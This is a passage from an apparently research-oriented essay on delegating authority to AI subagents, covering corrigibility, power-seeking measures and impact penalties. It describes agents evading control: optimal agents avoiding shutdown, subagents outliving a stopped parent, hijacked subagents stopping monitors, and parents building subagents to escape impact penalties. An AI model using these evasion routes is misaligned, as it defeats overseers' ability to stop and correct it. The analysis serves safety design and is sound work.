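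It is also hard to build a subagent that is both strong and stoppable. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) points out that a corrigible superintelligent agent would have to accept constraints that it could overcome. It might do so because it values accepting them, but someone would first have to solve the problem of giving it that value. An architecture that no level of ability could get around would also work, but nobody has demonstrated one. The paper leaves open whether such an agent might conclude by its own reasoning that keeping human trust is worthwhile. Strength therefore does not rule out corrigibility, but people have fewer other ways to control a strong subagent if its corrigibility fails.

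### Subagents that outlive their parent

Today's subagents can keep running after an attempted shutdown even if they have no motive to resist it. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) uses the term orphaned instances for subagents that continue unsupervised after someone terminates their supervisor agent, because the stop signal does not reach them. A system can also report that a task has stopped when it has not. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested the coding agents Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI and found that a task's identifier can refer to a wrapper around the running process, so stopping the task may leave the process running.

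*Safe AI Evaluation* (2026) lists other things that can survive when an agent is stopped: scheduled actions, programs the agent has launched, and saved instructions or shared memory that later affect other agents. Stopping the agent could also trigger new activity, for example if a scheduled job restarts any agent that has stopped responding. The paper calls for a shutdown controller with records that the agents cannot alter. The controller uses these records to cancel tasks, disable schedules and revoke access, and then checks for anything that could continue or restart, but it can't recall an email that has already left the company.

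Reid and colleagues recommend passing every shutdown on to the subagents below, giving each agent a time limit, and capping the number of subagents that run at once. Giving a subagent a shorter time limit than its parent is not enough if the subagent's limit expires later. *EffGen* (2026), a framework for agents that run on small language models, gives each subagent half of its parent's timeout by default, so a subagent that starts late could outlast its parent if its timeout is counted from its own start. The framework cleans up subagents automatically once they finish, but this does not stop one that is still working.

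Corrections can get lost in the same way as stop signals. In *When Child Inherits*, Cai, Zhang and Hei (2026) studied frameworks in which a subagent starts with a copy of its parent's memory that is never updated. If the employee tells the parent at minute 10 that a competitor's price list is a forgery, the web-only subagent, which started at minute 5, will keep using the list. Cai and colleagues propose that the parent record corrections in a shared log, which each subagent checks before relying on anything it inherited.

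### What a smaller grant still achieves

Someone can accept all of this and still favour the never-increasing rule, because it limits the damage when corrigibility fails. The rule restricts what a subagent can do if it is hijacked or if it keeps running after its parent has stopped. *Corrigibility Transformation* concedes that even an agent that accepts every update may do significant damage before anyone can request one.

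The rule is also easier to check. The recursive transformation needs a list of the actions that create incorrigible agents, and Theorem 3 needs an estimate of how accurately an agent has learned its utilities. A program can compare two grants without knowing anything about a subagent's goals. Cai and colleagues propose a registry that records each subagent's permissions at creation, refuses any that the parent lacks, and checks every later action against the record. The result does not depend on how the model reasons. (As with any comparison of grants, it can miss authority that a subagent gains through other programs.)

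The smaller a subagent's grant is than its parent's, the more protection this gives. But the rule allows the two to be equal, and they often are. *EffGen* passes on the parent's tools by default, and Li and colleagues found that subagents in the coding agents they tested inherit their parent's permissions. If such a subagent is orphaned, it has all the authority its parent had and no supervisor.

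The size of a grant is also a poor guide to how hard its holder is to stop. Permission to schedule jobs looks minor next to permission to read every customer file, but scheduled jobs let work continue after a shutdown. A designer who wants stoppable subagents should probably first withhold permission to schedule jobs and start new processes, even from subagents with broad read access.

When most current subagents fail to stop, it is because the stop signal doesn't reach them. Time limits and revoked permissions address much of this problem, whatever the subagent's goals are. The corrigibility researchers' argument is much stronger for a subagent that could work around those controls, because whether it stops would then depend on its goals.

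### Whether the right to stop others should shrink too

The right to stop another agent is a form of authority, so the never-increasing rule applies to it. But the rule alone is not enough, because a parent that may stop either of its two subagents could give one the right to stop the other without violating the subset condition. Cai and colleagues showed that a subagent in OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework, could stop a sibling because of an instruction in its own context. A hijacked subagent could use this ability to stop a sibling assigned to monitor the others.

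The formal policy lets an agent stop only its direct children, while the root may stop anyone. This is a problem in longer chains because an agent can have a permission that its parent lacks. If the root creates p, p creates c, and c creates d, then c may stop d but p may not.

The problem disappears if each agent may stop every agent below it. Let K(x) be the set of agents below x, and suppose p creates c. Every agent below c is also below p, and c is below p but not below itself, so K(c) ⊊ K(p). The right to stop others therefore shrinks at every step without a separate check, while each generation adds one more agent entitled to stop those below it.

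A monitor needs an exception to stop the agents it watches, because they are usually not below it. Cai and colleagues allow such explicit exceptions. How freely to grant them depends on how much harm a mistaken stop would do. Carey and Everitt call an agent cautious if people can always shut it down without expected harm. A false alarm would do little more than leave a cautious agent's work unfinished, so several agents could safely have the right to stop it. An agent halfway through a batch of refunds may not be cautious in this sense.

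The right to correct another agent needs tighter limits than the right to stop it. If a sibling follows its instructions, an agent that can rewrite them can cause anything the sibling can. The right to correct can therefore add all of the sibling's authority to the agent's own, while the right to stop the sibling adds much less.

A subagent must also recognise whose orders to follow. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes a corrigible agent, which defers to legitimate principals, from a submissive one, which follows any instruction. If the web-only subagent stopped whenever a web page told it to, any site owner could halt the employee's research. The subagent's parent can legitimately order it to stop but may not do so reliably. In Holtman's factory, the stop signal comes from the main agent, and without the correction that agent lobbies to delay the button press. The employee therefore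 needs a way to stop each subagent without going through its parent, and no agent in the tree should have permission to remove that mechanism.

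## The case from power-seeking theory for comparing power instead of permissions

A subagent with fewer permissions than its parent can still achieve more, for example because it runs on a better model. Power-seeking theory describes when agents have reason to gain control over their surroundings, and it offers a way to compare what two agents could achieve. Its best-known measure is POWER, which Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) defined in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* as an agent's average ability to achieve many different goals.

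### The definition of POWER

Turner and colleagues describe the world as a set of states. In each state the agent picks an action, which moves it to another state, sometimes with an element of chance. A reward function R gives every state a number and stands for one goal the agent might have. The agent's POWER in state s is

POWER_D(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E_{R∼D}[V*_R(s, γ) − R(s)].

- V*_R(s, γ) is the most reward the agent can expect to collect from s onwards if its goal is R and it always acts optimally.
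- γ is the discount rate, a number between 0 and 1. A reward t steps from now counts γᵗ times as much as the same reward now.
- R(s) is the reward of the state the agent is already in. The formula subtracts it because the agent can no longer affect it.
- D is a probability distribution over reward functions, and E_{R∼D} is the average over that distribution.
- (1 − γ)/γ scales the total back to the size of a single reward. Without it, the total would grow without limit as γ approached 1.

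Suppose the rewards of all states are independent and uniform on [0, 1], and the agent can move in one step to any of k end states, where it then stays. If the best of these is worth x, the agent collects x in every later step. That is a discounted total of γx/(1 − γ), which the scaling factor turns back into x. POWER is therefore the average of the largest of k random numbers. All k are below x with probability xᵏ, so the average is

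∫₀¹ (1 − xᵏ) dx = k/(k + 1).

Turner and colleagues give the values 1/2 for one end state and 2/3 for two. The general formula is a standard result about uniform random numbers.

Say the employee's agent can end its work in three ways: by filing a report, emailing customers or updating the price sheet. Its POWER is 3/4. A subagent that can only file a report or update the sheet has a POWER of 2/3. After shutdown, an agent has only one possible future, but its POWER is 1/2 rather than 0 because a random state is worth 1/2 on average.

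### What the theorems show

The central theorem is that state s tends to have more POWER than state s′ if s offers a copy of everything s′ offers and something more. The copy may involve different states, as long as the pattern of moves is the same. "Tends to" means that, for any distribution D, if we rearrange which states get which rewards in every possible way, at least as many of the resulting distributions give s more POWER than s′ as give it less.

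Another result applies to agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited future. For any given state, most reward functions, in the same sense, make it best for such an agent to settle elsewhere if it can. Shutdown is usually a single state that the agent can't leave, so optimal agents tend to avoid it. In Pac-Man, most reward functions favour staying alive, even though most of them look nothing like the game's score.

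However, seeking POWER is not always optimal. Turner and colleagues give an example with uniform rewards in which one action leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and another to a state with a POWER of 2/3. The agent can reach three end states after the first action and two of the same three after the second. The second action is optimal with a probability of 2/3, because the best end state is one of those two with that probability, and the first action is then a detour. The first action is optimal with a probability of only 1/3.

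Turner and colleagues acknowledge that the theorems cover only optimal behaviour in finite worlds that the agent can fully observe, and that they do not prove a superintelligent AI would seek power. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, extended them to many non-optimal ways of making decisions. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that an agent pursues its own rewards, so counting rearranged rewards reveals little about how it will behave.

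Thorstad illustrates this with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that replaces the single shutdown state. The agent can move freely within Dreamland but can never leave. The theorems imply that most reward functions would favour going there, so people could control dangerous agents by giving them many harmless states to move between. If we reply that a sensible agent would see all the states in Dreamland as much the same, we must also accept that the number of states is a poor guide to whether an agent will resist shutdown.

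A delegation rule can avoid most of this dispute, because it can compare a subagent's power with its parent's without assuming that either wants power. Dreamland does reveal a problem with the measure, though. Suppose a subagent can only save a price table, but can choose among four file names. If each name counts as a separate end state with an independent reward, the subagent's POWER is 4/5, which is more than the 3/4 of a parent that can email every customer. A sensible D would give the four names nearly equal rewards, but someone has to choose it. The choice of D can even reverse a comparison. Turner and colleagues point out that if D rewards only the shutdown state, an agent that has shut down has the most POWER.

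### When fewer permissions guarantee no more power

Turner and colleagues compare states and not agents, but a guarantee for subagents follows from their definition. Suppose that:

- the parent and the subagent start in the same state;
- the world responds to an action in the same way whoever takes it;
- both act optimally, with the same γ and D;
- in every state, the subagent's permitted actions are a subset of the parent's.

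Any policy (a rule for choosing an action in each state) that the subagent may follow is then open to the parent too. For each reward function, the best result from the smaller set of policies can't exceed the best result from the larger set. Averaging over reward functions preserves the inequality, so

POWER(subagent) ≤ POWER(parent).

This holds for every D, so the problem with the file names does not arise. If the parent may choose among the same four names and also send email, it has at least as much POWER as the subagent, however one counts the names.

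*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) proves a similar result without assuming that an agent's goal is a sum of rewards over time. It compares positions by the lotteries, or probability distributions over final outcomes, that an agent can bring about. One position gives at least as much power as another if its set of lotteries includes the other's, because an agent there can expect a result at least as good whatever its goal. Many pairs can't be ranked this way. For example, if one subagent can only send mail and another can only read the payroll, neither set includes the other. Tarsney shows that no general notion of power that is useful for most goals can rank every pair of options.

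A subagent can have strictly fewer permissions than its parent but the same POWER. For example, if the parent has two mail programs that do exactly the same thing, a subagent with only one of them can achieve just as much. Turner and colleagues call two actions equivalent in a state if they lead to the same next states with the same probabilities. A permission can also be redundant in a less obvious way. In one of their examples, an agent can stay in either of two states or alternate between them. Alternating is never better than staying in the better state, so losing the ability to alternate doesn't change the agent's POWER.

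Tarsney's proof suggests which restrictions reduce a subagent's power. If the parent can bring about a lottery that the subagent cannot, even by randomizing among its own options, that lottery is better for some goal than anything the subagent can achieve. The subagent then has strictly less power on average, provided that D gives some weight to such goals. Removing the only way to email customers therefore lowers POWER from 3/4 to 2/3, but removing a spare mail program leaves it unchanged.

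### How a subagent with fewer permissions can have more power

The guarantee fails when its other conditions are not met. The POWER values below follow from the k/(k + 1) formula, and in each case the subagent has fewer permissions than its parent.

| What differs besides permissions | Parent | Subagent |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | reaches 3 end states: 3/4 | reaches 2: 2/3 |
| Starting position | reaches 3: 3/4 | reaches 4: 4/5 |
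| Ability | may reach 5 but finds only 3: 3/4 | may reach 4 and finds them all: 4/5 |
| Time | reaches 3 before its deadline: 3/4 | reaches 4 before its deadline: 4/5 |
| Influence over others | reaches 3: 3/4 | reaches 2 itself and persuades a colleague to bring about 2 more: 4/5 |

A subagent with fewer permissions than its parent may still have more power if it starts from a better position. Suppose the parent may use a browser and send mail, while the subagent may only use a browser. If the subagent's browser is already logged in to the company's shop as an administrator, the subagent may be able to do far more. An experiment in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) is consistent with this. The paper measured empowerment, which is roughly how much an agent's action reveals about the state it will later be in. Agents on a simulated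 shop site had to find a password on a hidden page and log in. GPT-4o did so in 137 of 182 runs. Typing valid login details scored 0.268 bits on average, and typing invalid ones scored −0.094. (True empowerment can't be negative, but the estimate can.) The agent could click and type in the same ways before and after logging in, but afterwards those actions gave it access to much more of the site.

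A subagent's better starting position matters less if the parent can easily get there too. Turner and colleagues prove that if two states lead to each other in one step with certainty, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, their POWER differs by at most 1 − γ, which is 0.01 when γ = 0.99. So the starting positions to worry about are those the parent could not have reached itself.

**Ability.** POWER assumes optimal play, which can give odd results. Turner and colleagues note that some policy would have the reader buy the winning lottery ticket, but nobody would say the reader has the power to win. They therefore also define a version that uses the best policy the agent knows. Their example has five end states, two of which are each reached by a single action hidden among an astronomical number of others. With uniform rewards, an agent that acts at random has a POWER of 1/2, one that knows everything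 except the two hidden actions has 3/4, and one that knows everything has 5/6. If the fully informed agent lacks permission for one of the five end states, it still has 4/5. More generally, a subagent that can find all j end states it may reach has more POWER than a parent that can find only m, whenever j > m, no matter how many more the parent has permission to reach.

Song and colleagues found effects of this kind in language models. Removing the instruction to reason in writing lowered empowerment from 0.19 to 0.01 bits in a grid navigation game, and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. More memory also raised empowerment. In a simulated airline service desk, where three sizes of the same model had the same tools, the score rose from 0.59 for the smallest to 0.74 for the largest. These models are old now, but the tests show that changing an agent's model, prompt or memory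 can change what it controls while its permissions stay the same.

The same experiments suggest caution about using such a score to approve subagents. In a retail version of the service desk, where all three models failed almost every task, the smaller models scored higher because they made invalid tool calls that produced many different error messages, and the estimate counted this variety as control. In another test, a model scored well partly because it left the simulated website for the real internet in 40% of its runs. Leaving the site didn't help with its task, but a safety team would want to know about it.

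The standard formula for power has no deadline, so the state has to include the time left. A subagent allowed to work past its parent's deadline therefore starts in a different state and may reach outcomes that the parent doesn't have time to reach. The expiry check that Sharma and Shah require would prevent this, but it would not stop a faster model from getting more done before the same deadline.

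**Influence over others.** Suppose a parent agent and its subagent are both allowed to write to a colleague who approves refunds. If the subagent gets its way because it writes better, its advantage is ability, since the parent could have sent the same words. If the colleague trusts messages from the subagent's role more, the same message has a different effect depending on which agent sends it. The billing program that accepted rows only from "price researchers" was an automated example of this. Song and colleagues say their measure does not capture indirect influence over other agents' beliefs and decisions, so a low score isn't evidence that a subagent is unpersuasive.

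### Measures for several agents

In the original definition of power, other agents are just part of the environment. *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games*, a 2021 post by Stavrianos and Turner, treats them as players with their own goals. A player's power is then the best reward it can expect given how the others act, averaged over the goals it might have. It is highest when the others always carry out the player's orders, and lowest when they sabotage everything it does.

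The post proves a theorem about constant-sum games, in which one player's gain is always the others' loss. The sum of the players' powers is at least the fixed total reward, and equals it only when every player responds optimally to the others. Two beginners at chess can both have the power to win, because each could exploit the other's mistakes. As they improve, that extra power disappears. If a subagent's goals oppose its parent's, some of its power may come from the parent's carelessness. A parent that checks its subagent's work can reduce that power without changing any permission.

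When all players want the same thing, one player can gain power without another losing it. *Game theoretic alignment in terms of attainable utility*, a follow-up to the post, describes a partial result of this kind. A parent and a subagent with the same goal can both have a great deal of power, so a high score for the subagent does not by itself indicate conflict.

More recent work drops the assumption of optimal play. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, developed a measure of people's power that an AI system could try to increase, and they revised it in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026). Let C_g be the probability that a person attains goal g, reduced if it takes a long time. The person's power in bits is

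I = log₂ Σ_g C_g^ζ,

where ζ is greater than 1, and they suggest 2. Someone who can choose among k goals and attain any of them for certain has log₂ k bits. Three such goals give 1.58 bits and two give 1 bit, while a person whose only possible outcome is certain has 0. The exponent rewards reliability. A choice between two certain outcomes is worth 1 bit, but a choice between two coin tosses, with four possible results, is worth log₂(4 × ¼) = 0.

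The probability C_g depends on how the person behaves, including habits and mistakes, and on what everyone else is likely to do. The formula can therefore include differences in ability and cooperation that standard POWER leaves out. Heitzig and Potham apply it to people, but one can use it for agents too. Suppose a parent on a weak model can attain each of three goals with probability 0.6, and a subagent on a strong model can attain each of two of them with probability 0.9. Ignoring delays, the parent has log₂(3 × 0.36) = 0.11 bits of power and the subagent has log₂(2 × 0.81) = 0.70 bits. The subagent has considerably more power even though it has fewer options. The formula is difficult to apply because someone has to estimate all these probabilities.

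### A parent that fully commands its subagent

A rule that a subagent may have no more power than its parent is almost impossible to break if the subagent does whatever the parent asks, even though the rule sounds stricter than one about permissions. The parent can issue refunds, or do anything else the subagent can do, by telling the subagent to do it. Apart from the small delay in passing on the order, the parent's power is therefore at least as great as the subagent's. This follows from the definition of POWER when the parent's environment includes the subagent's obedience, and it matches the case in which Stavrianos's teammates carry out every order.

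The parent in the earlier example has permission to reach five end states but can find only three, so its POWER is 3/4. It creates a subagent with the same permissions on a stronger model, which can find all five and has a POWER of 5/6. If the subagent is obedient, the parent only has to describe what it wants, so its own POWER also rises to 5/6. The subagent then has no more power than its parent and passes the test, even though creating it made the parent more powerful.

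A subagent that ignores the parent's requests also has a POWER of 5/6, because POWER is an average over goals, regardless of the agent's actual goal. But in this case the parent's POWER stays at 3/4, so the subagent fails the test. For a strong subagent, then, the comparison mostly tests whether it obeys, which corrigibility researchers try to establish directly.

An obedient subagent may also bring permissions that its parent lacks, such as the right to issue refunds, granted by an independent authority. If a parent with three end states gains command of a subagent that can reach two others, the parent's POWER rises from 3/4 to 5/6, while the subagent has only 2/3. The parent could keep adding such subagents, and each would pass the power comparison. (The combined power of several limited subagents is a separate problem.) Li and Dennis, in *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative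 Reinforcement Learning*, warn that training a group of agents only for task reward can concentrate power, so that one agent's failure or hostility ruins the result for all. A parent with many obedient subagents holds this kind of concentrated power, and an attacker who hijacks it can use them all.

The test has to compare the subagent with a parent that works alone and can't create subagents. The strong subagent then fails, because 5/6 is more than 3/4. Comparing it with the parent as it was before the subagent existed isn't enough, because the parent could already create subagents. If the parent knew that it could create a strong and obedient one, its POWER was already close to 5/6. Penalties on changes in the value an agent can attain also depend on a baseline like the parent working alone.

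It also matters who controls the extra power. If the parent obeys the employee, the employee can now achieve more, which is the result Heitzig and Potham want from AI systems. In the 2025 version of their measure, people plan as if the AI will take the worst action it has not ruled out. An AI can therefore increase people's power by committing to respond to certain commands in certain ways. If the parent does not obey the employee, the same obedient subagent makes the parent harder to control. The subagent's power relative to the parent's is the same in both cases, so a designer has to compare what the employee can achieve with and without the subagent.

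## What impact-measure research found about agents that build subagents

An impact penalty reduces an agent's reward when the agent changes the world, or its own power over the world, relative to a baseline. It is meant to limit the damage an agent does while pursuing a badly chosen goal. In 2020 Stuart Armstrong found that an agent can often escape such a penalty by building a subagent, because the penalty still measures the parent while the subagent does the work.

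### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, proposed a penalty called attainable utility preservation (AUP). The designer writes a goal reward R for the task and adds several auxiliary rewards R₁, R₂ and so on, which stand for other things the agent might be able to do. The agent doesn't have to pursue the auxiliary rewards. They serve only to measure how its abilities change:

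PENALTY(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · PENALTY(s, a) / SCALE(s)

Qᵢ(s, a) is the largest total discounted reward of type i that the agent could collect if it took action a in state s and from then on pursued only that reward. The symbol ∅ stands for doing nothing, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. SCALE(s) is usually the sum of the Qᵢ(s, ∅), so that the penalty doesn't depend on the size of the auxiliary rewards.

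Suppose there is one auxiliary reward, and the agent could collect 10 units of it after doing nothing or 12 after taking a certain action. With λ = 0.5, the penalty for that action is 0.5 × 2/10 = 0.1. An action that lowered the amount to 8 would receive the same penalty.

Turner and colleagues penalised gains in an agent's abilities as well as losses because of how an agent might respond to shutdown. If an agent expects a shutdown and hides, it keeps abilities it would otherwise have lost, which counts as a gain. A penalty on losses alone would not penalise this, so it would give the agent no reason to accept correction.

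In tests on small grids, as few as five randomly generated auxiliary rewards were enough to stop the agent from causing side effects that nobody had described to it, such as irreversibly pushing a crate into a corner.

### Three baselines

The penalty depends heavily on the baseline, which is the state the designer compares the agent's situation with. One option is the state of the world when the agent started. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) tested this baseline in a simulated sushi restaurant with a conveyor belt. Once a customer eats the sushi, nobody can restore the starting state, so an agent with this baseline takes the dish off the belt before the customer gets it.

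The inaction baseline is the world as it would have been if the agent had never acted. Measuring impact against this baseline doesn't penalise the agent for the customer's meal, but it can give the agent a reason to undo a rescue. Suppose a vase on a belt will fall off the end and break if the agent does nothing. An agent with a reward for rescuing the vase takes it off the belt, collects the reward, and then puts it back so that it breaks, because this returns the world to the baseline and ends the penalty.

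The formula above uses the stepwise inaction baseline, which is what would have happened if the agent had done nothing on the latest step only. The formula therefore penalizes each action once, when the agent takes it, so the agent has no reason to undo its own work.

One step can be too soon to compare acting with doing nothing. In one test by Turner and colleagues, the agent shuts down unless it disables its off switch within two steps. If it does nothing on the first step, it can still disable the switch on the second, so waiting barely reduces its ability to stay on. Disabling the switch immediately therefore has a penalty of only 1 before scaling. If the comparison were with being off, the penalty would be 1/(1 − γ), or 250 with their discount factor of 0.996. To address this, they used an inaction rollout, which compares the two situations after several further steps of doing nothing.

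With the stepwise baseline and rollouts, AUP passed all five tests. It failed the vase test with the inaction baseline, and two tests with the starting-state baseline. The stepwise baseline was clearly the best of the three for an agent working alone, but the weakest against subagents.

### A subagent that costs nothing to build

Armstrong set out the problem in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*. A robot moves around a grid, one square per turn. Three parts lie next to it, and it can assemble them into a second robot with the same abilities.

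- The first time any robot steps on a blue button, the goal reward pays 1.
- The first time any robot steps on a red button, a single auxiliary reward pays 1. The red button stands for power that the designer doesn't want the robot to gain.
- A short corridor leads past the red button to the blue one. A long, winding corridor avoids it.
- A one-way door just before the blue button lets robots through but not back.

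The parent starts eight moves from the red button, so V, the maximum auxiliary reward it can attain, is γ⁸, or 0.66 if γ = 0.95. V rises as the parent gets closer to the button.

Under the stepwise baseline, the parent can avoid any further penalty by doing nothing once the subagent exists. The baseline is also for the parent to do nothing, so there is no difference to penalize, whatever the subagent does.

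That leaves the act of building. Armstrong gave a general argument for the simplified case in which the parent can build the subagent in a single action. The parent gives it the following program: if the parent heads for the red button, take yourself apart; otherwise, go for the blue button. Now consider Q(s, build), the auxiliary reward the parent could attain after building. By definition, this assumes that the parent goes on to pursue the auxiliary reward. In that case the subagent takes itself apart, and the parent is left where it would have been if it had done nothing. So

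Q(s, build) = Q(s, ∅),

and the penalty is zero. In reality the parent pursues nothing at all, and the subagent is free.

The argument has two conditions. First, the subagent must be able to tell what the parent is pursuing, which the parent can arrange by signalling through its movements. Second, the subagent's activity must not produce more auxiliary reward than the parent could get for itself, or the parent's best policy would be to do nothing and let the subagent act. As one commenter put it, the parent should build a subagent slightly worse than itself at the auxiliary goal and release it, so the subagent that escapes is weaker than its parent by this measure.

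Assembling a subagent normally takes many steps, and V might rise at any of them. Armstrong conceded that this was the part of the case most open to criticism. In the gridworld, the parent can avoid the problem by attaching the subagent's legs last, but there is no proof either way about whether such an order always exists.

An earlier post, *Appendix*, shows how powerful the subagent can become. The robot walks down a long corridor lined with alcoves, and any robot that enters one can teleport from then on. The red button can be reached only by teleporting. The penalty works well on a lone robot, which zigzags down the corridor to stay exactly two moves from the nearest alcove. But if the robot has parts available, it builds a subagent while keeping that distance. The subagent walks into an alcove and teleports to the blue button. This is worthwhile whenever walking would take at least three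 turns longer than building.

### From "don't be able to" to "don't do"

The inaction baseline works better. In the first gridworld, nothing happens unless the robot acts, so the baseline value of V stays at γ⁸. Armstrong considered penalizing gains in V, losses in V, and both.

A parent can earn more by building a subagent than by working alone. Alone, it has to stay at least eight moves from the red button, so it takes the long corridor, reaches the blue button in 28 turns and earns γ²⁸ = 0.24. A subagent can use the short corridor and reach the blue button in nine turns. If building the subagent takes five turns, the reward is γ¹⁴ = 0.49.

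The subagent incurs no penalty for passing next to the red button because V measures how soon the parent could get the button pressed. The subagent could press it in one move, but it won't, and the parent is still eight moves away. This works only if the parent can't give the subagent orders. If the parent could tell it to go south and it would obey, V would rise to γ = 0.95 and the penalty would be 0.95 − 0.66 = 0.29. The parent also has to hard-wire the subagent's program early, since being able to reprogram it later might count as power too. A penalty on gains in power can therefore reward a parent for building subagents it can't command or correct, which is close to the opposite of what corrigibility researchers want.

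The impact measure still restricts the subagent. If the subagent's program moved it over the red button, the parent could obtain the auxiliary reward just by waiting, and V would rise towards 1. The subagent can therefore have the ability to press the button as long as it doesn't use it, whereas the parent must not gain that ability at all.

In one variant, the penalty encourages the parent to build a subagent. This variant has no one-way door, so the last part of the long corridor also brings the parent too close to the red button. Every route the parent could walk therefore incurs a penalty, and building a subagent can be the way to get the blue button pressed with the smallest penalty.

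A penalty on losses applies when the parent becomes less able to reach the red button. Armstrong moved the button 15 moves away and left the subagent without legs, so the parent has to hand over its own legs. If the subagent is independent, the parent's V drops from γ¹⁵ = 0.46 to 0, and the parent is penalized. Sending the subagent to press the red button doesn't help, because the button gives its reward only once and V is 0 afterwards. An obedient subagent avoids the penalty, because the immobile parent can still order it to press the red button. This is consistent with the purpose of the penalty, since the parent has kept its power.

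**Both.** The parent now needs a subagent that it controls partly, but not too much. In the version where only the subagent has legs and the red button is eight moves away, the subagent must always be ready to obey an order to press the button, and must always take exactly eight turns to do so. Armstrong compared this to carrying little cash but keeping a bank card. Each further auxiliary reward adds another such constraint. Armstrong expected an intelligent subagent to cope, and noted that it only had to bring the penalty below what the parent would otherwise incur, not to zero.

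The post summarises whether a subagent can neutralise each type of penalty:

| What the penalty measures | Stepwise inaction baseline | Inaction baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Changes in the world, whoever causes them | yes | no |
| Losses of the agent's own power | yes | no |
| Gains in the agent's own power | yes | mostly |

The first row includes Armstrong's older "twenty billion questions" measure, which tracks the expected values of a huge number of facts about the world. The penalty is the same whichever robot changes a fact. Relative reachability, which Krakovna and colleagues introduced, penalises an agent for making states of the world harder to reach. With the inaction baseline, it also still works when the agent builds a subagent. Subagents weaken AUP most, because it was designed to limit gains in power.

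### Can better penalties catch the subagent?

One commenter argued that inaction rollouts already deal with much of this problem. A rollout simulates what happens while the parent does nothing, so it includes the subagent's actions. If the designer picks an auxiliary reward that the subagent's activity would trigger, the parent will be penalized for building the subagent. The commenter suggested a reward for being in any state other than the one before the subagent existed.

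In a comment on *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, Armstrong replied that a commenter's proposal would require a general definition of a subagent, "a very tricky unsolved problem". The commenter answered that the designer need only recognise the starting state. That seems right, but a reward based on recognising the starting state would respond to any lasting change, including a saved report. Armstrong's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that a penalty deters the parent only if building the subagent is penalised more than the alternatives. Building a subagent that can finely adjust the auxiliary rewards may be penalised less than almost anything else useful the parent could do.

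Both agreed that with rollouts, creating a subagent amounts to switching from the stepwise baseline to the inaction baseline for the rest of the task, which may benefit the parent. For example, when an agent drives along a winding road, the car would crash if the agent stopped acting at any moment, so the stepwise baseline with rollouts can penalize it for every turn of the wheel. The inaction baseline doesn't, so the agent could avoid a long series of penalties by having a subagent drive.

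The rollout also has to use the same idle policy as the baseline. If the rollout assumes that the parent follows some other policy, the subagent can behave well when the parent follows that policy and act without restriction otherwise. The parent never actually follows that policy, so the subagent is unconstrained.

In the comments on *Appendix*, Flo, who summarised the post for the Alignment Newsletter, raised a different doubt. An agent that can build subagents may get most of its attainable reward from that ability. If it has parts for only one subagent, building a general-purpose one rules out building a specialist for any of the auxiliary rewards, and that loss might itself bring a large penalty. This could deter some parents, but it depends on parts being scarce, and software agents can usually start another copy easily.

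Turner called the problem the main open challenge in impact measurement and soon proposed a repair. The new penalty drops the auxiliary rewards and charges the agent for becoming better able to achieve its own goal:

λ · max(E[V_R after a] − E[V_R after ∅], 0) / (V_R(s) − Q_R(s, ∅)).

V_R is the most goal reward the agent could attain. A subagent that kept V_R low to avoid the penalty would also limit what the parent could achieve, so there seems little point in building it. A critic objected that this version of the penalty could no longer prevent side effects such as broken vases, because it measures only how well the agent could achieve its own goal.

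Armstrong found a way around it too. Suppose the subagent normally takes N turns to build. The parent programs it to hold both of them back for one turn before pursuing the goal if it is finished in N turns, but to start immediately if it is finished in N + 1. Continuing to build and pausing for a turn then lead to the same expected reward, so the penalty is zero. Once the subagent exists, the parent does nothing, as before. Turner thought this was probably another fixable flaw in how the penalty handles inaction, but accepted that the problem had survived every other improvement, which was some evidence that it was harder.

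Armstrong sees subagents as only a convenient illustration of the problem. The penalty depends on what the agent could do in future, so an agent can evade it by restricting its own future actions. In the first gridworld, a parent that made itself unable to turn while walking could go straight down the short corridor. It would pass the red button without ever being able to step on it, and V would not rise. Turner largely agreed.

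### What the authority rule would add

In Armstrong's extreme case, a parent agent is boxed inside its own subagent. The subagent has committed to obey the parent, but only in circumstances that will never arise, and the parent never speaks. The subagent is in effect the same agent under a weaker penalty, and nothing stops it from gaining a great deal of power.

A penalty on the parent's power misses this because it doesn't measure the subagent's power. The never-increasing rule compares the subagent's authority with the parent's, so it forbids the arrangement if the parent's restrictions are limits on its authority. A parent without permission to enter the short corridor couldn't create a subagent that had it, however clever the subagent's program.

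Armstrong's parent, however, can walk down the short corridor and only loses points for doing so. Its subagent can take the same actions, so the two have equal authority and the rule as stated allows the subagent. To forbid the near-copy, the rule would have to cover restrictions as well as permissions, so that any penalty or instruction that binds the parent also binds the subagent. The same problem can occur in ordinary software. For example, the employee might tell the parent to make no lasting changes to customer records, and the parent might create a subagent with the same permissions but leave that instruction out of its prompt. Comparing the two agents' permissions would not reveal the omission.

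The continuous rule would block some of the other tricks if something outside both agents enforced it. In one version of the teleporter example, the subagent dismantles its parent so that the parent can't incur penalties. A dismantled parent has no authority, so under the rule the subagent would lose its authority too. The rule would also stop a parent from giving its only legs to a subagent, since the subagent could then do things that the parent no longer could.

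Under attainable utility preservation (AUP), an agent that gives up its ability to turn lowers its measured power, which lets it go where the penalty would otherwise have kept it out. Under the authority rule, an agent gains nothing by restricting itself, because it would only have less authority to use and pass on. But the rule doesn't limit side effects, which AUP was designed to do, so a root agent with broad permissions can still break a vase while carrying out its task.

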